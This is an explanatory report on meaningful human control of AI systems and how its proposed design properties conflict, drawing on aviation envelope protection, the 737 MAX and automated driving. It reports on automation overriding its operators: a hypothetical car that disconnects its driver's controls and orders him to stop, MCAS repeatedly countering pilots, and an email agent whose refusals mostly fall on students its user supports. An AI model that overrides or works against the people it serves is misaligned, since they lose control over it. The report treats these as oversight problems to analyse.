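# Conflicts among the actionable properties proposed for meaningful human control

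## What meaningful human control is and the four properties proposed for it

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep enough control over an AI system to be held fairly responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software. In 2018 two philosophers at Delft University of Technology proposed a theory of it with two conditions. In 2022 a larger Delft group turned the theory into four properties that designers can build into a system. These properties can conflict, and anyone who designs or judges such a system needs to know where.

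### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine does harm, people hold its maker or operator responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this practice fails for learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. They therefore cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. According to Matthias, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm for which no person can properly bear responsibility.

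The argument depends heavily on prediction, but an operator who cannot foresee a particular output may still know quite well where the machine is reliable and where it is not. The case for meaningful human control in effect depends on this looser knowledge, combined with the right kind of influence, being enough for responsibility.

### From weapons to a general principle

*Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on UK weapons policy by the British campaign group Article 36, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had said in a 2011 note that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensor data could be "entirely legal". Article 36 replied that a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing, because a human always sets some of a mission's parameters.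 It demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements: the people involved must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; an operator must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use without an agreed definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says the term was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still had no universally accepted definition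 eleven years later. The Red Cross was still appealing for meaningful human control over the use of force in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November during a week of negotiations in Geneva. Those talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

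### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing morally significant. Even a person with causal influence may misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond well in the circumstances.

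Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the theory of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for everyday actions. On that theory, the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. The first requirement fails when an agoraphobic sees a person in the street who needs help and knows that helping is right, but cannot go out. The mechanism does not respond to a reason that the agent accepts. The second fails after brainwashing, when the mechanism may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

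Responsiveness becomes *tracking*, the condition that a system's behaviour varies with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and is usually illustrated with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room but stays still when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature and not humidity. A system under meaningful human control should respond to human moral reasons in the same way that mercury responds to temperature.

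Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by responding to the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The test for tracking is therefore counterfactual, and a system passes only if its behaviour would have changed to match had the relevant fact or reason been different. To pass, a weapon must both register whether children are present at the target and then change its behaviour as its users' moral reasons require.

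The definition does not settle whose reasons count. They may be those of designers or legislators, so a car can be under meaningful human control while it disregards its driver's private reading of the traffic rules. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter view, on which the system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not merely the considerations that happen to move them. The dispute matters for design because, on the stricter view, a system's faithful obedience to its operator can itself be a failure of control.

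Ownership becomes *tracing*, the condition that a system's behaviour is traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. For example, a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With an autonomous system, the responsible person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which these kinds of understanding are split between people. Programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No single person has both the moral and the technical understanding, so there is a responsibility gap.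 Similarly, a thermometer's mercury may follow the temperature exactly even when the person in front of it has no idea what a thermometer is.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, and both are still used. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies them to technologies for managing crises and calls meaningful human control the main ethical and legal strategy for preserving responsibility. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, AI agents make the conditions harder to meet than the original formulations anticipated. For example, an agent may perfectly follow the reasons closest to the task but fail to follow the more distant reasons behind it.

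### The four properties

The tracking and tracing conditions define what an engineer must achieve but give very little guidance on how. In 2022, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft drew on engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design to provide more of that guidance. They took the two conditions as given, brainstormed solutions that might satisfy them, and grouped the results into four properties. This is a sensible way to produce a list, but it does not ensure that the properties are compatible.

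Their paper uses two cases throughout. The first is a conditionally automated car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver may take both hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over on request. The car does not monitor the driver's state; when it needs help, it shows a visual alert and sounds a loud signal. The second is a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews. It learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews to relate facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who go through. Neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

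The **domain property** requires that the system's moral operating domain is explicit and that the AI stays inside it. This domain, called the "moral operational design domain", consists of the situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought to be used to drive nails. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which their automation functions, and the moral domain adds a moral limit to this technical one. For the car, the reasons that shape the domain include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. For the hiring system, they include less discrimination and applicants' say over how they present themselves. An explicit domain supports the tracing condition by making people aware of the moral stakes and their own part in them. An AI that stays inside the domain behaves as people think it should,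 which supports the tracking condition.

The **representation property** requires people and AI to have appropriate and mutually compatible representations (mental models or their software counterparts) of each other, the task and its context. If the driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software assigns control to the driver, nobody is driving. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software may each represent "teamwork" differently. The property supports tracking, since a system cannot respond to human reasons that it represents wrongly or not at all.

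The **authority property** requires that people and AI have the ability and authority needed for people to act on their responsibility. Ability covers the skill, information, time and tools an agent has to control the system. Authority is the degree to which an agent has permission and the means to exercise control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt from earlier work on human–machine systems the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. Formal authority is therefore not enough. A driver who has lost track of the traffic may have the final say over the car but be unable to use it, and a manager who merely signs off on the software's recommendations is in much the same position. The paper does not explicitly assign this property to either condition, but it plausibly serves both, because a capable person can bring a straying system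 back into its domain, and tracing is of little use if it leads to someone who could not have acted.

The **traceability property** requires explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link is a decision-maker's awareness of responsibility when making a decision, even if the AI carries it out. The backward link is the means to find out afterwards which human decisions led to an outcome, and it depends on records of choices about design, policy and use. This property supports tracing but, as its authors acknowledge, requires more than the 2018 condition did. An investigator must be able to inspect the connection, whereas before it was enough that a person with the right understanding existed.

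*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which reports an experiment on partially automated driving, cites the list as one of the frameworks that put tracking and tracing into practice.

### What the authors claim, and where conflicts would hurt

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call each of the four properties necessary "from a design perspective", meaning that a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. Having all four is not sufficient. Each property comes in degrees and has several dimensions, and how much is enough depends on the context. From this they conclude that improving a system in one or more of the properties will lead to better tracking or tracing, and therefore to more meaningful human control.

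That last step is the doubtful one, because it does not follow from the others, although the paper introduces it with "consequently". Even if control disappears when any property is wholly absent, and every property comes in degrees, it does not follow that the other three stay fixed when a designer raises one. If they do, the claim is very plausible. But designers add an alarm, a log or a second steering input, and each of these may affect several properties at once. The phrase "tracking or tracing" raises a similar difficulty, because a change could fit it by improving tracking while making tracing worse. Since both conditions are necessary, it would be odd to call the result more control without knowing how much tracing was lost. The paper mentions tensions among moral reasons and among stakeholders when a team defines the domain, but it does not discuss tensions between the properties.

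Such conflicts come in three kinds. The division is this report's own and not the Delft group's.

- Two requirements cannot both hold: a car that refuses every command to leave its moral operating domain cannot also give the driver authority to take it outside.
- Two requirements compete for the same time or attention: a recruiter who must record a reason for every decision has less time to examine the applicants.
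- A means to one property damages another: when driver and software steer together, the driver stays able to act, but it becomes harder to establish afterwards whose action turned the wheel.

These kinds of conflict need different remedies. Extra time or staff may relieve competition for attention, and a designer can sometimes replace a damaging means with a harmless one. If two requirements contradict each other, engineering cannot satisfy both as they stand, so someone has to weaken one or decide that the system should not operate in that situation.

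## Setting moral limits on a system while leaving the operator free to act

The domain and authority properties conflict at the limits of the moral operating domain. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) recommend technical means of keeping a system inside those limits, but they also say that people, not AI agents, must decide if and when the system should cross them.

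How much these two demands conflict depends on what the limit binds, and the paper is ambiguous about this. The domain property as stated confines the AI agent, but the paper's practical advice is to constrain the whole human–AI system, which includes the operator. If the limit binds only the AI, the car stops driving itself at the boundary and the driver takes over, whereas if it binds the whole system, the driver cannot cross the boundary either.

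### From a list of elements to an enforced boundary

Designers start by listing the elements of the situation, including material ones, such as road layout, obstacles and weather, and relational ones, such as how the car and nearby pedestrians are likely to interact. Anything missing from the list cannot mark a limit, so it doesn't affect what the software does. A longer list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so operators still need authority to act on facts for which the system has no category. For example, a driver may notice that a school has just let out, or a recruiter may notice that a stammer has lowered an applicant's score.

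The next step is to collect stakeholders' moral reasons through interviews, workshops, and reviews of literature and past cases. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed experts on automated vehicles and sorted their answers into thirteen categories of reason, including safety, legality, comfort and environmental responsibility. They then showed the experts a case in which an automated car, taking its passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it.

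Only one expert, the only one with a background in the law of automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake, even across the lines, and mentioned traffic flow, emissions, frustrated passengers and the stress on a cyclist with a car close behind. Safety was a reason for both choices, since overtaking is risky but so is a growing queue of impatient traffic. In a later dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes that human reasons do not work as fixed values and that their bearing on a vehicle's behaviour depends on context. This is a problem for the authority property, because designers collect reasons long before the trip and the operator may have a good one that arises only on the day.

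Someone then has to draw the domain's boundary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect it to stay blurred, because morally relevant matters are hard to measure and people disagree about them. If the designer puts crossing the double line outside the domain, a driver who agrees with the experts who favoured overtaking needs authority to override the car. If the designer puts it inside, the car may break the law on the driver's behalf, and the driver needs authority to stop it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues propose an order of priority: safety always comes first, obeying the law is the default, and carefully limited departures are allowed when obeying the law would defeat a more important value and safety is fully maintained. This order is sensible, but someone on the road still has to judge whether safety is fully maintained.

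The conflict becomes a contradiction when the limits are enforced. For material limits, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside or outside a mapped area. For relational limits, they suggest envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take a machine outside its operating limits. For moral limits, they mention probabilistic guarantees on what the system will do, but they doubt that these would hold in the real world. A geofence that keeps cars out of a pedestrian zone would also stop a car carrying an injured passenger, because it responds only to the car's position. If the driver cannot switch it off, the driver loses the authority to decide whether to enter the zone.

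### Hard limits, soft limits and warnings in aircraft

Envelope protection comes from aviation, where the "envelope" is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs before any control surface moves, so the computers can also restrict those inputs. Airbus (2023) says it extended this protection to all critical operating limits with its digital fly-by-wire system, which it largely introduced on the A320 in 1988. These limits are hard, meaning that in normal operation the pilot cannot exceed the set pitch, bank or load factor (the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight).

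Boeing took a different approach with the 777, which the magazine Airways sums up as "command, don't constrain". As the pilot nears a limit, the controls become heavier and the crew gets visual and audible warnings, but the pilot can still exceed the limit. Aviation Today (1999) reported that Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, favored such soft limits. Rogers conceded that a load above 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but argued that flying into a mountain would damage it more. Pilots like Rogers wanted to be able to exceed 2.5 g to avoid such a crash.

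A good reply in defense of hard limits is that a pilot who cannot overstress the aircraft can pull back fully and at once, without judging how much is too much. The limit removes a choice that few people could make well in two seconds, so it may improve the pilot's ability to use the authority that remains. The disagreement then depends on whether emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed the limit are more common than those in which a pilot would exceed it by mistake. Rogers shows that the first kind is possible, but not how often it happens.

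A hard limit is also only as reliable as the data behind it. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, describes an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet in October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes. These included false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. According to FlightGlobal, the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. The pilots could do little in that time.

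Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists among the contributing factors that the manufacturer's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes of this kind. This is another incomplete list, this time in the system that enforces the limits. However, Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators as saying they knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. Without some estimate of the accidents envelope protection has prevented, one accident in 28 million hours is weak evidence against it.

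The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an override can exist without giving the crew control. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (DW, *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out the mechanism.

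A false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS. The pilot could counter it with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset the software, which gave another nose-down command five seconds later if the false reading continued. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position. After several commands, the aircraft was too far out of trim for the crew to counter using only the elevator, the surface that the control column moves. The pilots therefore had the authority to oppose each command, but lost the ability to do so as the commands accumulated.

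Warnings did not fill the gap. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional indicator. Training and procedures were also a weak substitute. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser as an interim measure. The second crash came four months later. Flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not manage the stabiliser's movement together with the failed sensor's other effects in the cockpit.

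Boeing's redesign of MCAS reversed envelope protection by limiting the software instead of the pilots. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and stops moving the stabiliser before the crew loses the elevator movement needed to control the aircraft's pitch. This is probably aviation's most useful idea for reconciling the domain and authority properties, because the limits on the system also preserve the operator's ability to act.

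The comparison with moral limits is weak in one obvious respect: engineers can measure a load of 2.5 g, but there is no such number for treating an applicant unfairly or for following a cyclist too closely out of impatience. Hard limits therefore make most sense where the boundary is clear and people largely agree on it, as with a ban on driving along a pavement outside an emergency. Where the boundary is less clear, a soft limit better fits the Delft group's demand, because the operator can cross it, but only deliberately. A warning alone leaves the operator the most authority but also depends most on the operator's attention.

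### Proximal and distal reasons

An operator's wishes can conflict with the designers' limits, but people also have reasons that conflict with one another. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) arrange reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as a driver's present intention to brake or steer left. Distal reasons are more complex and further from the action, such as the plan to get home safely and, further still, the values and norms that designers and lawmakers bring to the system.

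Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer an example of how a car could use this scale, in two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy distrusts automation and steers her car home through fog. The car lets her steer until it detects a wreck she has not seen and swerves around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car follows the plan. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects his controls, pulls over and orders him to offer help.

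Lucy's case is easy to accept because the car serves one of her own purposes. John's car overrides both his present intention and his plan for the evening in favour of a duty to rescue. The tracking condition may be satisfied, but John has no authority at that moment. Under the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, it would be unfair to hold him responsible for having stopped if another car runs into his while it stands in the fog. That responsibility belongs to whoever decided that cars must stop, and if no such person accepts it, the boundary has created a responsibility gap.

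A fixed boundary works like the first rule with no exceptions. Designers and lawmakers set it in advance for everyone, and the operator's present intention counts only within its limits. A white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF places both the technical operating domain and legislation on the distal side of the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their two rules favour safety and social norms over individual freedom, and that other rules could give users more control. They leave open which distal reasons a car should follow, because reasonable people may disagree.

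It is often right to favour distal reasons over proximal ones. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. It did not respond to his more distal intention to arrive alive, because it neither detected the lorry ahead nor slowed to a stop after he ignored repeated requests to stay alert. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. The double yellow line case is different, because the driver can see that the lane is empty and the distant lawmaker could not.

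One alternative is to let the system weigh the reasons in each situation. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, can do this in the cyclist case. The study compared the model's decisions with and without explicit human reasons in its instructions, while varying the time to collision with oncoming traffic, whether there was a car behind and how long that car had waited. The stated reasons moved the model's decisions towards what experts recommended, but the model responded to some changes more than others. This is encouraging for tracking but less so for the domain property, because a limit that emerges from uneven weighing is no longer explicit, and a driver who cannot predict the limit will struggle to know when to step in.

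Operators can also exercise their authority before and after the system acts, rather than during. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that the person who delegates work to an AI agent write down purposes, limits on what the agent may do, relevant values, and triggers that return control to a human. The person then reviews what happened and revises the document. In the paper's example, an agent manages a researcher's correspondence. It has a reasonable justification for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, whom the researcher is committed to supporting. Nobody would notice this pattern by approving each refusal separately. Revision makes the limits less rigid, but it helps only with harms that someone can still correct later, so it is of limited use to a driver about to crash.

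### When reasons do not settle the choice

All of this assumes that once the right people's reasons are on the table, they favour one course of action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often do not. Reasons underdetermine a choice when they fail to show that one option is better and also fail to show that the options are equally good. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. (If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary on one side ought to decide the matter, and usually it would not.)

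Kozlovski describes an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, and several responses are defensible. More data or computing power would not reveal a best response, because there may not be one. A designer could give each consideration a number and have software compute the best response, but the numbers would be more precise than the values they represent.

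Kozlovski thinks neither the moral operating domain nor the proximity scale solves the problem. The domain can exclude some reasons, for example by forbidding a car to judge whether its passenger should be going to a casino, but the remaining reasons may not settle the choice. The proximity scale could settle it if every reason had a numerical value, but that assumes a common unit, which may not exist.

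The objection to the scale is only partly convincing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and their two rules need a ranking but no unit of measurement. A ranking is enough when a driver's impulse conflicts with a traffic law. It doesn't help when two reasons are about equally distal, such as the law against crossing the line and a social norm against crowding cyclists. So Kozlovski's conclusion still holds for conflicts between values at the same level, which are the conflicts a team faces when it draws a moral boundary.

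Kozlovski mentions several solutions but leaves their development to future research. A designer can arbitrarily adopt one precise version of a vague standard, which turns that arbitrary choice into a fixed limit. On the philosopher Ruth Chang's view, a person can commit to one of the options and thereby create a new reason for it. This gives the authority property a much stronger role, because the operator's choice legitimately settles the matter rather than serving as a backup for a faulty boundary. The system can also decline to make a recommendation, which returns the decision to a person each time. Kozlovski warns that this could severely limit a system's usefulness if such cases are common.

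### Handovers at the boundary

When a conditionally automated car leaves its domain, control usually passes to the driver. A cautious designer who is unsure about wet roads, roadworks or cyclists on narrow lanes will exclude them all, which makes the domain easier to defend but means the car reaches its edge more often. Drivers also take over by choice. In the cyclist case, five of the experts whom Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed expected or described the driver taking over to overtake, mostly because the car would obey the rule and the driver was in a hurry. A strict boundary can therefore lead a frustrated driver to carry out the manoeuvre it forbids.

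One expert in the same interviews asked for a clear and timely warning, so that drivers can regain awareness of the situation before they resume control. Another warned against relying on constant alertness at all, since attention naturally declines when people supervise without doing anything. These are individual judgements rather than measurements, so they do not establish how many seconds a driver needs to take over safely. Aviation offers firmer evidence about design. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. It applied this requirement even to an extremely remote computer failure, for which Boeing added a monitor that shuts down the faulty commands. It is hard to justify making a car's safety depend on a commuter's reaction time when regulators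 do not accept such dependence for two trained airline pilots.

An invented example shows how the number of handovers matters. Suppose that a car with a narrow domain hands over control 500 times in 10,000 km and that 1% of these handovers fail, giving 5 failures. A car with a wider domain hands over only 50 times in the same distance. Its drivers get less practice and are more surprised, so 3% of handovers fail, giving 1.5 failures. The wider domain has fewer failures although each handover is three times as risky. Its failure rate would have to reach 10% before this advantage disappeared.

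That calculation leaves out the other 450 situations, which the second car now handles by itself. The second car has 3.5 fewer handover failures, so it has fewer failures overall only if its automation fails in fewer than 3.5 of those 450 situations, or about 0.8%. The comparison also treats all failures as equally harmful. If the rarer handovers occur in worse conditions, and each failure does more than about 3.3 times as much harm, the narrow domain is safer even if the automation never fails. Before narrowing a domain to improve safety, a designer therefore needs to estimate at least how often people fail at the boundary, how often the machine would fail beyond it, and how harmful each kind of failure is.

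When the driver doesn't respond, a car can also leave its domain by slowing down and stopping somewhere safe. This limits the harm from a missed handover, provided that the driver can still take over in time if stopping would be more dangerous. The problem is easier for the hiring system, which can pass an unusual application to a recruiter who has days to read it. A narrow domain there requires more staff time but no quick reactions, so an employer can reduce the conflict by paying for more staff hours.

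## Building shared representations while keeping the operator alert

A handover at the boundary works only if the driver knows the boundary is near and the car's software can estimate reasonably well whether the driver can take over. The representation property requires this kind of mutual knowledge. But operators who feel they understand a system and that it understands them may see less reason to watch it. They then still have the authority to step in but are less able to do it, so work on the representation property can weaken the authority property.

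### What each side must represent

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect both people and software to represent the task and its context, who does which part of the work, the outcome people want, and what each party can and cannot do. Both must also represent the moral reasons that shape the moral operating domain, and update those representations when the reasons change. The software has to allow for people's physical and mental limits, and people have to know the software's weaknesses so that they don't rely on it too much.

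Designers choose how much detail the system represents. To pass a pedestrian safely, a car may need only the person's position and path, or it may also need their height, age and intentions. If the software represents a child at the kerb only as a slow-moving object, it cannot respond to the reason most drivers would have for slowing down.

To be compatible, the driver's and the car's representations need only contain enough for each to predict the other wherever their actions depend on each other. They need not be identical, so the driver's can leave out the settings of the steering controller and the car's can leave out the reason for the trip. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend a method called coactive design for finding where the actions depend on each other. Designers work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what the two should communicate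 and when.

### How designers build them

People can learn about a system from training, messages and explanations of its outputs. They can also learn by using it, if its designers have made its decisions easy to follow. Ecological interface design helps by presenting complex data in a form that suits human perception, such as an airspeed scale with the unsafe range marked in red.

Software can infer people's intentions from their behaviour. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would make a person's actions sensible. It assumes that people plan fairly rationally, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that it can recover preferences by itself, because human planning systematically departs from that assumption. A tired driver who drifts to the left, for example, may look like one who prefers the left. A system can also start a manoeuvre gently and check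 whether the person seems aware of it before committing.

*Cyber Racing Coach*, a 2025 paper on teaching advanced driving skills, describes haptic shared control, in which driver and automation turn the same steering wheel at the same time, so each can signal its intended direction to the other as a force. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. Their hit rate was 15.2% with this kind of guidance and 21.2% under manual control.

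These methods suit different jobs. A recruiter has time to read an explanation, but a driver in traffic does not. The driver can notice a force on the steering wheel almost immediately, although the force cannot convey a reason.

### Explanations and over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If explanations gave people an accurate picture of a system, people should follow its correct advice more often and its incorrect advice less often. In several recent experiments, people given explanations followed correct advice more often but did not follow incorrect advice less often.

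In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a short explanation, and some saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical data alone. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate verdicts also made people follow correct advice more often, but made them reject wrong advice less often.

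The separate verdicts had this effect when they agreed with each other. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Outside a laboratory, agreement usually carries some information, so trusting it is not foolish. But visible disagreement did not change people's decisions, which is odd because disagreement has to count against the advice if agreement counts in its favour.

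In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most participants could not solve, and made half of the AI's answers wrong. Explanations that gave only reasons for the answer made participants accept more correct and more wrong answers. Explanations that gave reasons for and against it helped them accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones.

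The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, 80 people solved verbal logic questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The group with explanations more often followed correct advice and more often recovered from wrong advice.

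The table gives the rates without and with the added information. For the logic questions, catching wrong advice also required finding the right answer.

| Added information | Followed correct advice | Caught wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a price verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts from photographs and data (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
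| Argument for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| The model's raw reasoning (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4% → 75.0% | 45.8% → 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| Explanation in verbal logic (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Palod and colleagues call raw reasoning persuasive but not informative, which is harsher than their figures justify. Raw reasoning helped people recognise correct answers and did not change how well they detected wrong ones. Their overall accuracy equalled that of people who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw two-sided arguments caught about seven more wrong answers in a hundred, but this advantage is uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

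Explanations probably helped so much with verbal logic because readers could check each step against the question. Cohen and colleagues also gave 27 people visual puzzles, where this is harder. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation. The results for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the logic explanations came from a newer AI model and may simply have been better.

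Other results also suggest that people do better when they have material they can check or a reason to doubt the AI. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing users how confident the system was improved their reliance, while written explanations left it about the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less, by their own account, and people who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This result is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence.

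An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept an AI's advice can still improve the average result, because the AI is usually right. In the used-car experiment, the explanations and separate verdicts together raised correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and caught wrong advice 8.4 points less often. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the change in correct decisions is 9.6*p* − 8.4(1 − *p*) points, which is a gain of 5.1 points at *p* = 0.75. If people responded to advice in the same way when the AI was less accurate, the gain would disappear at about *p* = 0.47 and become a loss of 3.9 points at *p* = 0.25.

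This matters because an operator is there mainly for the situations the automation handles badly. A display that looks helpful over a month of use can still do harm in those situations.

### Two drivers on one wheel

These experiments gave people a case to judge and time to judge it, but a driver who supervises a car must also notice when a judgment is needed. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by George and colleagues at Delft, tested this with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. They could steer the simulated car but not change its speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h. On a two-lane rural road, they had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the path of oncoming traffic.

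Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated runs, four in each of two modes. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a light touch, and gradually resumed once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

Every automated run contained a silent failure, in which the car steered into a motorcyclist's path without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might make such errors.

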